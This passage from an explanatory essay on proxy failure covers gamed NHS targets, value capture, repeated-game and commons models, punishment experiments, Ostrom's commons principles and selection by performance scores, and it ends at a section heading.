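The English star ratings test whether a proxy can serve its goal under heavy pressure, because patients do want shorter waits. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. Once the target counted heavily in the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, although more people were using them.

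These figures alone cannot show that the ratings shortened waits, since waits might have fallen anyway. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar public health services but did not publish such ratings or tie sanctions to them. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* (2014), in which the London School of Economics describes its own research, treats this comparison as the next best thing to an experiment. At the end of March 2003, England reported that almost nobody had waited more than 12 months for a first planned admission to hospital. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Reported waits in those three countries had not generally improved. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, had no doubt that the approach worked in England, and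 wrote that waits there fell "sharply and steadily".

The comparison has two weaknesses. Anything else that changed only in England at the time could have contributed, and much of the data came from the organizations being rated. Bevan and Hood found evidence that some of this data was false. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and the number of recorded responses jumped at the eight-minute mark instead of falling gradually. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category, and others put in more than 50 per cent.

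Hospitals found ways to meet the emergency target without treating patients any faster. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for others who needed those ambulances. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Another rule required that patients get a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

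Patients' accounts give some idea of how much of the improvement was real. For 2002–03, official figures showed 139 of 158 hospital organizations seeing 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey reported waits that short. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, but hospitals still reported far better results than patients remembered.

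Planned admissions are harder to judge. National auditors reported in 2001 that nine hospital organizations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002, spot checks at 41 organizations found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. False records therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between England and Scotland, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine or how much it had harmed other care.

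Other care clearly did suffer at one major hospital, where the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the real number was probably higher. This could have happened even if the figures for new appointments were accurate. The pattern is the same as in the table of drill and discussion, with patients in place of pupils.

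### When people adopt the number as their own

The managers and teachers in these cases may still have cared about patients and pupils while they worked to the target. In value capture, people come to care about the number itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen sets out three conditions for this in *Value Capture* (2024). First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, which is typically simpler and often a number. Third, they let that version, unchanged, dominate their reasoning in that part of their lives.

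One of his examples is a couple on holiday in Europe who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. Although nobody was paying them to walk, they refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not reached their daily step goal.

Nguyen uses the ranking of American law schools to distinguish value capture from a response to rewards. He relies on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among law school applicants. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, many had their own missions, such as serving poor communities nearby. After the rankings began, a school that stuck to such a mission fell in them and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave theirs up. Their administrators may have disliked the rankings as much as ever, but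 many applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake, and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

The difference between proxy capture and value capture matters for reform. If the rankings lost their influence over donors, an administrator who had missed the old mission could go back to it, but an applicant who had never formed any other idea of a good school would have nothing to go back to. Value capture also removes a safeguard. Under proxy capture, people inside the institution still know that the measure is wrong and may complain or leak information, but once they have adopted the measure as their own value, they may no longer see anything to complain about.

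It is hard to tell which of the two is at work. Employers care about law school rankings too, so an applicant who chases rank may be making a sensible investment. Nguyen grants that this is true of some applicants, but not of most. He also discusses how governments responded to the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The United Nations committee behind the index warned at length that it was a gross simplification, yet governments became eager to move up it, though this brought no concrete reward. But a public ranking can itself be a reward or a punishment, as the English officials who named and shamed hospitals understood, so a government may have wanted the prestige without believing in the index.

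People can undergo value capture without changing how they describe their values. A researcher may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, while judging her papers by their citation counts and writing more like the successful ones. Nguyen calls this application capture, because she relies on the number when she applies her values to a decision. He has seen groups agree that they care most about something like curiosity, then make their daily decisions by whatever clear figure is available.

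People can also use a number as a tool without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps in order to feel better can ask after a few months whether she does. If she would give up counting when the answer was no, she is still judging by her own idea of health. Nguyen notes that many cases of capture begin this way, and that years later people find they have forgotten the larger purpose.

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad. He accepts that people often choose it, as when they buy a Fitbit to motivate themselves, and that taking a value from outside is not wrong in itself, since everyone gets values from other people. But he argues that people need to adjust their values to fit their own lives, and that adopting a measure unchanged prevents this. When he took up rock climbing, he tried at first to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began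 to enjoy it once he looked for elegant climbs instead. An institution's metric has to be easy to count and mean the same thing everywhere, so its designers cannot tailor it to each person or department that might adopt it.

### Remedies and their costs

Chicago's retest was an audit, and it worked well against outright cheating. The district used the results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt thought that proper safeguards, like those for college entrance tests, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost, but they doubted that anyone could prevent every way of gaming the system. Other researchers had found schools feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during testing.

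Auditing also depends on someone wanting to know the results. England had plenty of health inspectors, but their checks on the figures behind the ratings were patchy. Bevan and Hood called this an "audit hole" and pointed out that a government that claims credit for shorter waiting times has little reason to look closely. Soviet supervisors' own success depended on the same figures as the factories', and they had often gone along with the gaming or even encouraged it. Auditing the figures would not have helped the eye patients, because they could lose their follow-up appointments without anyone falsifying anything.

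A second remedy is to use several measures, which should be harder to game than one. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining the measures into a single score. The English ratings did combine them, and a few key targets counted far more than the rest. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. Using more measures also adds paperwork, and a manager has to judge criteria such as integrity rather than measure them. Thomas and Uminsky do not report whether Clifford Chance's lawyers behaved differently under the new criteria.

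One alternative in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A school could pay one teacher a bonus for results in basic skills and another a fixed salary to lead discussions. The first teacher would then have no other task to neglect for the sake of the bonus. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which would be hard in an eye clinic where the same doctors see new and returning patients. The other option in the model is to weaken the bonus, but this reduces effort on the measured task. The reduction can be large. Ambulance services had an eight-minute target for years before much depended on meeting it, and in that time some missed it by a wide margin.

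Under Bevan and Hood's proposal, managers would know the general standards and procedure in advance, but would not learn exactly what officials measured, or when, until after the assessment. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed sets them off. The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, shows how secrecy might help. Researchers later calculated that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it.

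This was a proposal, not a trial, and secrecy has drawbacks. People cannot work towards a standard they don't know, and they have reason to resent a penalty they could not have foreseen. Outsiders also lose the chance to object to a bad measure before it does harm. Monitoring strict enough to catch a killer like Shipman would also put many innocent doctors under suspicion of murder, whether or not they knew how the monitoring worked.

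The remaining option is to rely more on professional judgment, by trusting the staff or sending experienced people to look. Inspectors can learn things that statistical returns miss. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates, and some of its staff were distressed by what was happening. Bevan and Hood suggest that a visit might have revealed this when statistics alone had not.

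Bristol also shows the danger of leaving professionals to judge themselves. The unit did not hide its results, and the official inquiry said the people there cared about their patients, yet the problem lasted long enough to become a national scandal. St George's in London, by contrast, reported its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before anyone ordered it to. Long waits were a less dramatic drawback of trusting professionals. The health service had left doctors broad freedom over treatment since 1948, and waits had been a chronic problem for 40 years before the targets.

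## Coordination traps and what keeps them stable

The two bus companies, Harbour and Hill, are in a coordination trap, so audits and better measures would not lengthen their drivers' breaks. Such a trap can persist for two reasons. Each company may gain by cutting breaks whatever the other does, or each may be willing to give longer breaks if the other does too, but doubt that it will.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

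Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, would call the contest over breaks a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. To cooperate is to do what would benefit everyone if everyone did it, which here means keeping the long break, and to defect is to do the opposite.

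These are the monthly profits from the earlier example, with Harbour's first in each cell:

| | Hill keeps the long break | Hill cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harbour keeps the long break** | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| **Harbour cuts it** | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

Harbour's best choice does not depend on how far its managers trust Hill. If they think that Hill will keep the long break with probability q, they can expect

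keeping: 100q + 70(1 − q) = 70 + 30q

cutting: 120q + 90(1 − q) = 90 + 30q.

Cutting earns Harbour 20 more than keeping the long break for every value of q, so it remains more profitable even if Harbour fully believes a promise from Hill. The companies can escape only if something changes the payoffs. If the town fined a company 25 a month for short breaks, Harbour would earn 95 by cutting and 100 by keeping the long break when Hill keeps it, and 65 by cutting and 70 by keeping it when Hill cuts.

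In a stag hunt, each side would cooperate if it were sure that the other would. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who could catch a deer only if everyone stayed at his post, while any one of them could run off and catch a hare alone. Suppose Harbour and Hill could sell a joint ticket, but only if both install card readers:

| | Hill installs readers | Hill does not |
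|---|---|---|
| **Harbour installs readers** | 120, 120 | 80, 100 |
| **Harbour does not** | 100, 80 | 100, 100 |

This game has two equilibria, one with readers on every bus and one with none. If q is the probability that Hill installs readers, Harbour does better by installing them when 120q + 80(1 − q) is more than 100, which is when q is more than one half. Harbour's managers will therefore install readers without a fine or a payment if they are confident enough that Hill will too. A contract that binds each company only if both sign would get readers onto every bus, because neither company risks anything by signing.

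Assurance can still be hard to get. If a company that installed readers alone would make 20 instead of 80, Harbour would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that Hill would install them too. If the ticket needed ten companies and each of the other nine was 95 per cent likely to join, the chance of all nine joining would be only about 63 per cent. All ten might then hold back even though each was fairly reliable.

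Either game can leave people in a coordination trap, but the games differ in whether people have a reason to return to it after leaving together. Once all the companies have readers on every bus, none has a reason to take them out, but companies that have restored the long break can each gain 20 by cutting it again the next morning.

### A thousand fish farms

A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a pasture or a fishery. The biologist Garrett Hardin popularized the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" for what happens when each user takes too much. Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms sharing a lake in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an older critique of strict free-market politics. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. A farm can stop its waste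 with a filter that costs $300 a month.

If k farms pollute, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $700 | – |
| **1** | $699 | $999 |
| **300** | $400 | $700 |
| **400** | $300 | $600 |
| **1,000** | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 no matter how many others have done the same. He also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so the farms together are $700 worse off. Once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. But a farmer who was the only one to switch his filter back on would lose another $299.

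In Alexander's story, all but one of the farmers join a Filter Pact, then gradually leave it when they see the holdout's profits. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste crosses the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to filter. Any reliable penalty above $299 a month would be enough.

An enforceable contract could also work, depending on its terms. If it takes effect only when all 1,000 farms sign, the last farmer to decide chooses between $700 and nothing. He has good reason to sign, but he can also hold out for a payment. If the contract needs fewer signatures, each farmer would prefer to stay outside it. With m members, each member earns m − 300 dollars, so the smallest contract worth joining has 301 members. Each member would then earn $1, while each of the 699 farms outside would earn $301.

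Alexander's real example is the cod fishery off Newfoundland. He argues that it collapsed because no fisher would hold back while rivals took what he left, and he thinks strict government quotas could have saved it. But enforcing a limit does not help much if the limit is based on a bad measure. Canada did set quotas from the 1970s, and for years they were too high, partly because scientists overestimated how many fish there were.

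Some problems look like stag hunts but also contain a prisoner's dilemma. Alexander imagines a company with a million customers who each spend $100 a year. The company does something terrible that brings in an extra $10 million. Its customers could buy from a rival for $50 more, but a boycott works only if more than 100,000 people join, so nobody wants to start alone. Assurance that others will join isn't enough to solve this, because a customer who is sure that plenty of others will boycott can save $50 by not joining.

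### A rule that everyone hates

In the traps described so far, people defect because they gain from it. Punishment can also keep people in a trap that benefits nobody. Alexander describes a country in which everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day. All citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Everyone hates the system and nobody is in charge of it. He calls this a "dictatorless dystopia", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

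Citizens may obey the rules without supporting them, or even thinking that many others do. Suppose a man counts a lifetime of shocks as a loss of 100 and death as a loss of 1,000. He will obey as long as he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the others would kill him for stopping. Yet if everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. This makes the country more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. The ban on speaking out prevents people from reassuring each other.

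*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, an online dialogue, gives a numerical example. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. They would all like it to be 30. But everyone sets 99, and if anyone goes lower, everyone sets 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns his dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round, but makes the next round one degree hotter than usual. Refusing to join the punishment doesn't help either, because it cools that round by 0.7 degrees but brings another round at 100. If the prisoners care about the next round nearly as much as this one, nobody gains by acting alone.

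Readers who commented on the dialogue noticed that this is fragile. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30, the average falls to 98.6 even if the other 98 punish them forever, so two people can escape the trap together even though one person can't do so alone. The folk theorems mentioned in the dialogue's title show that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, good and bad. They don't show which outcome is likely, or how anyone would come to adopt such a strange rule.

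Alexander's country would be harder to escape, because its citizens kill rebels instead of making everyone equally uncomfortable. Two people who stopped the shocks together would both die. A real weakness is that enforcement depends on witnesses who report what they see, so a family at home could quietly stop. But affection is not always enough to defeat such a rule. One commenter compared the dials to honour killings, in which parents kill their own children partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't.

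The system could therefore last a long time and then collapse quickly. Each violation that goes unpunished lowers people's estimate of the risk of punishment. When some people's estimate falls below 10 per cent, they stop complying too, and others see that they go unpunished.

### Playing the same game again

The bus companies choose their breaks repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each keeps the long break until any company cuts its break, then cuts its own permanently. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value today, in pounds, of a pound the owners will receive next month. δ is lower if the owners are impatient or if the contest might end before then.

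If both keep the long break, Harbour's profits are worth

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ).

If Harbour cuts the break now, it makes 120 this month and 90 in every later month, which is worth

120 + 90δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the break is at least as good as cheating when 100 ≥ 120(1 − δ) + 90δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. By cheating, Harbour would gain 20 once and lose 10 in every later month, so an owner who cares enough about those months will not cheat. The threat is believable because once both have returned to short breaks, neither can gain by changing back alone.

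Cheating must also be noticed quickly. If Hill takes three months to notice, Harbour collects the extra 20 three times, and the threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.87. If it takes a year, the threshold is about 0.97. A known final date also undermines cooperation. In the last month there is no future cooperation to protect, so both companies cut the break. That leaves nothing to protect in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Cooperation between companies can also harm others, since they can keep fares high in the same way, without a written agreement.

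By this calculation, the fish farms should find cooperation easier than the bus companies do. A farmer who cheats gains $299 once and then loses $700 a month if everyone else stops filtering, so δ needs to be only about 0.3. But with a thousand farms, accidents would trigger this threat far too easily. If each farm's filter fails by accident in one month out of a thousand, there is only about a 37 per cent chance that every filter works in a given month. The farms would probably return to full pollution within a few months.

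In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of the theory, Wolitzky explains that results for small groups often fail in large ones because information is scattered and at least a few people will probably behave irrationally. He argues that large communities need to punish particular offenders instead of withdrawing cooperation from everyone, which takes a lot of information and communication.

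The online marketplace eBay collects some of that information through ratings, so future buyers can learn that a seller is dishonest even if the seller never deals with the same buyer twice. But sellers retaliated against buyers who criticized them, which discouraged honest reviews, and in 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

### Paying to punish

Someone who punishes an offender usually has to give something up, while the whole group benefits. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can therefore exploit those who do it. If everyone did this, nobody would punish, and the original problem would return.

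Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would punish anyway. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Every token a student put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one student kept everything while the other three gave everything, that student ended with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

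The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish. After seeing what the others had given, a student could pay one token to cut another's earnings by 10 per cent, or pay more to cut them further. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others got new partners each round. Nobody could identify anyone else or build a reputation.

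| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New partners each round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

If all the students had cared only about money, nobody would have paid to punish in the last round and, reasoning backward from that round, nobody would have contributed in any round. But in the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of students gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. When they couldn't punish, 53 per cent of the same students gave nothing in the last round. The less a student gave compared with the others, the more they punished him. An earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports that free riding made cooperators angry, which may be why they were willing to pay to punish it.

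At first, the fines and the cost of imposing them outweighed the gains from higher contributions. Groups that stayed together were better off with punishment from the fourth round onwards, and were about 20 per cent better off in the last round. Students with changing partners were better off only in the last two rounds.

A much larger experiment suggests that the costs of punishment often outweigh the benefits. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 set-ups with 7,100 people. They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 if everybody gave everything. In the main set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people had, but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. People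 in these games already gave a lot without punishment, so there was less to gain than in Zurich.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In a second set of games, which Alsobay and colleagues repeated several times for greater precision, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst set-up and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The most important feature was whether players could talk to each other. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. The cost and strength of the punishment, which many earlier studies had examined, hardly helped to predict the outcome.

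Combining official rewards with informal punishment may also be unwise. In Fuster and Meier's experiment in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, people who had a monetary incentive to contribute punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the incentive.

### How villages have managed shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had faced these problems for generations. In her Nobel lecture, quoted in *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, she asked whether rational individuals are "hopelessly trapped in dilemmas". Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many people who were not trapped. They shared common-pool resources, which people can use up but cannot easily stop others from using.

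In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check whether someone had kept to this limit, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and whoever was due at one would be there to notice an intruder.

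Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. Here they are with an invented application to the fish farms:

| Principle | On the lake |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | A register lists the farms that may use the lake |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Filters run longer in summer, when waste does more harm |
| **Users help to make the rules** | The farmers vote on the filter rules |
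| **Monitoring** | An inspector who answers to the farmers tests the water |
| **Graduated penalties** | A first lapse brings a warning, and repeated lapses bring large fines |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | A local panel hears complaints within days |
| **Recognition from outside** | The government lets the farmers run their own association |
| **Layers of organization** | Each bay has its own group, and a council covers the lake |

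Under the "cut forever" strategy, accidents would ruin cooperation among a thousand farms. With graduated penalties, a farmer whose filter breaks gets a warning and the others keep filtering. The inspector catches cheating sooner. Meetings let the farmers talk, which mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment.

Ostrom compared cases, so her evidence cannot show how much each principle contributes. Villages with good rules may also have found cooperation easier for other reasons. Wolitzky describes research in rural Kenya that suggests one such reason. In areas with more ethnic diversity, school committees put less pressure on parents who had not paid their fees, schools raised less money, and wells were in worse repair. The researchers thought that people could apply social pressure within an ethnic group but not across groups.

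Some of Ostrom's cases failed. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, newcomers kept arriving, and the fishers, who used different kinds of boats, never agreed on effective limits. Even her successes were fairly small in scale. The groups she studied had between about 50 and 15,000 members, and each resource lay within a single country.

Size alone need not prevent cooperation. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that in earlier experiments, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 when each token contributed paid 0.3 tokens to every member. But the larger groups had far more to gain, since a token then produces 30 tokens in a group of 100 and only 1.2 in a group of four. In a large commons, a person usually gets back a much smaller share of what he contributes. A student in Zurich got back 0.4 of every token, while a fish farmer gets back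 $1 of the $300 he spends on his filter.

In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues explained why local lessons might not carry over to global resources such as the climate. More people from more varied cultures have to agree, conditions change faster, and there is only one planet to experiment on. International agreements also bind only the states that consent to them, whereas a village can fine a herder who never voted for the rule about cows.

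## How competition removes those who hold other goals

In the traps described so far, people respond to what they stand to gain or lose. Competition can also change an institution without anyone changing their behavior, by removing those who behave differently. Of the five bus companies imagined earlier, the three with long breaks lost their routes. If long breaks were 45 minutes and short ones 20, the average break fell from 35 minutes to 20, although no company changed its breaks.

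Selection of this kind has three requirements. The members of a population must differ in some trait, such as the length of their breaks. The trait must affect how long members survive or how fast they grow. It must also persist, either because members keep it or because newcomers inherit or copy it. If the companies drew lots every month to set their breaks, closing three of them would not make next month's breaks any shorter.

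Selection often works alongside incentives, but reform affects the two differently. If the town fines companies for short breaks, managers who follow incentives can lengthen the breaks the next day. But if managers stick to their habits, the fine helps only companies that already give long breaks, and none are left in this town.

### Survival without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could often predict how an industry would change without assuming, as they commonly do, that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. He objected that managers cannot do this, because they don't know in advance how each choice will turn out. Competition still removes the firms that make losses and leaves those that make a profit, whatever their managers had in mind.

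He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might praise their foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has switched roads.

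His wage example is closer to real life. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour and more machinery have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers for each machine, and a survey of employers would not reveal why.

Alchian left foresight out of these examples to make the mechanism clear, then added some back. Firms copy what seems to have worked for others, and sometimes they improve on it by copying it imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

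Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started. The survivors are not necessarily good at what they do either, because competition, as Alchian put it, is like a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

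### An island of rats

Scott Alexander tells a story in which selection destroys something that everyone enjoyed. The first rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. They multiply to 10,000, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each new generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

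How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the foragers start as 1 per cent of the population and leave 5 per cent more surviving young per head than the artists do. The ratio of foragers to artists starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. For the foragers to reach 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise to 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times its starting value. The number of generations n is therefore given by

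1.05ⁿ = 9,801, so n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188.

| Generations | Foragers, with a 5% advantage | Foragers, with a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 1% |
| **50** | 10% | 1.6% |
| **100** | 57% | 2.7% |
| **188** | 99% | 6% |
| **924** | almost 100% | 99% |

After fifty generations, nine rats in ten still make art, and a visitor might think the foragers were an oddity. But once the foraging sect exists, art can vanish without any more artists giving it up, as long as artists leave slightly fewer descendants than foragers do.

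The result also depends on how reliably young rats take after their parents. Suppose 1 per cent of the foragers' young take up art, while all the artists' young remain artists. With a 5 per cent advantage, the foragers no longer take over completely, and artists level off at about 21 per cent of the population. With a 1 per cent advantage, the young who take up art cancel out the extra young, and the foragers never spread.

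The artists were safe at first because the rats had slack, meaning more resources than they needed to survive in a competition. When food is plentiful, artists may raise as many young as foragers, in which case foraging brings no advantage. Even if foragers always left 5 per cent more young, the artists would still multiply until the island filled up. If the island began with 100 rats and the artists doubled every generation, it would be full in about seven generations, and only 1.4 per cent of the rats would be foragers.

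The slack disappears because rats with spare food breed until none is left over. Alexander compares such times to a whale carcass reaching the sea floor, where the first animals to find it eat well until they have multiplied and used it up. Slack lasts longer if something other than food limits the population. If owls caught so many rats that the island never filled, every generation would have spare food, and rats that made art would be at no disadvantage, provided they were no easier to catch.

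### When survival depends on a score

In many institutions, people survive or fail according to a numerical measure of their performance. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of science, the researchers who publish the most pass on their methods to the next generation. Less rigorous methods produce more papers, so they spread, even though no researcher lowers her standards in response to an incentive.

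Their model leaves no room for researchers who care about good science. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, added such people to see whether they could stop the decline. He simulated 100 people who compete on a score, each with a way of working that lies somewhere between serving only the score and serving only the goal. In the main version, the angle between score and goal is 45°. For 10 units of effort, a person then produces:

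| Way of working | Score | Contribution to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Entirely for the score** | 10 | 7.1 |
| **Halfway between** | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| **Entirely for the goal** | 7.1 | 10 |

In the model, someone who works entirely for the goal needs 41 per cent more effort to match the score of someone who works entirely for the score. The burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, so she bears twice the burden to keep up.

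In each round, people adjust how hard they work. Those who score below a threshold then each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their place to a newcomer, who copies a randomly chosen winner's way of working with a small random change. Stronger competition means that more people fall below the threshold.

When people cared only about winning, their ways of working shifted towards raising the score, and did so faster under stronger competition. When they also cared about the goal, the shift stopped partway, even though competition did not spare people who served the goal. It stopped because those who served the goal least got little satisfaction from their work and made less effort, so some of them fell below the threshold even though they could score more easily.

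People moved toward working purely for the score, but they stopped at about the same point however strong the competition was. Braganza calls this state lock-in, because it is stable even though everyone in it values the goal and knows how little they contribute to it. Stronger competition did make people unhappier and discouraged many from trying. Over 10,000 rounds, people served the goal best when only about a fifth of them fell below the threshold. When Braganza let people choose their way of working in each round instead of only inheriting it, they ended up about twice as far from working purely for the score.

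The brake in this model works only if people try harder when their work serves a goal they value. Braganza cites research in which both kinds of motive affect effort, but says that direct experimental support for the model's form is still scarce. The brake would fail if, for example, a scientist who dislikes chasing publications but fears for her job worked just as hard as one who enjoys her research, which might happen. Some evidence supports Braganza, since Smaldino and McElreath's own data on sample sizes in published studies fit a partial decline better than a complete one.

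### Proxy failure without intention

John, Caldwell, Braganza and colleagues (2024) extend the argument beyond human institutions in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They propose that a proxy comes under pressure to depart from its goal whenever something rewards or selects by the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well.

People sometimes exploit such a gap deliberately, as when residents of Hanoi bred rats in 1902 to collect a bounty on rat tails. But the theory does not require intent. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place. A biologist once watched 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. Speed is a rough sign of health, but strong forelimbs also make an infant faster, so a weak infant that has put its growth into its forelimbs can beat a healthier one.

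The contest can also escalate. In primates and horses, mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign of whether an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved to produce a similar hormone themselves. Mothers evolved to require more of it, and embryos now produce very large amounts. John and colleagues compare this to grade inflation, in which employers and universities expect higher marks as high marks become common.

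An institution that withdraws from such a contest on its own can end up worse off. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. The case fits an argument Braganza described in his earlier paper, that anyone who starts pursuing the goal itself while others do not loses the competition, and the system carries on as before.

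A proxy under pressure does not always fail, because selection may also act on whoever uses it. A mother that picks weak offspring will have fewer descendants, so selection should favour mothers with better ways of testing their offspring. Some biologists even assume that any lasting signal must be reliable, though others dispute this. Similarly, a company would not survive if its internal targets led it to make unusable products (interview, University of Bonn, 2023).

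Braganza doubts that anything similar protects science or the market as a whole, because neither belongs to a population of rival systems from which the bad ones disappear. This may be too strong, since countries compete and copy one another's institutions, but countries rarely disappear when they choose badly. Slack can therefore help or harm, depending on who has it. It can let a bus company allow long breaks, but it can also let a council keep a bad measure of punctuality for years.

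One reply published alongside the article argued that universities have gone further than the theory describes, because different groups there worsen one another's proxy failures and outsiders exploit those failures. Another noted that people often turn to measures because they think personal judgement is unfair, and that measures bring a different kind of corruption. John and colleagues define proxy failure to mean only that a proxy has moved away from its goal. People may still be better off with a flawed proxy if the goal is too complicated to measure.

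### How strong selection is

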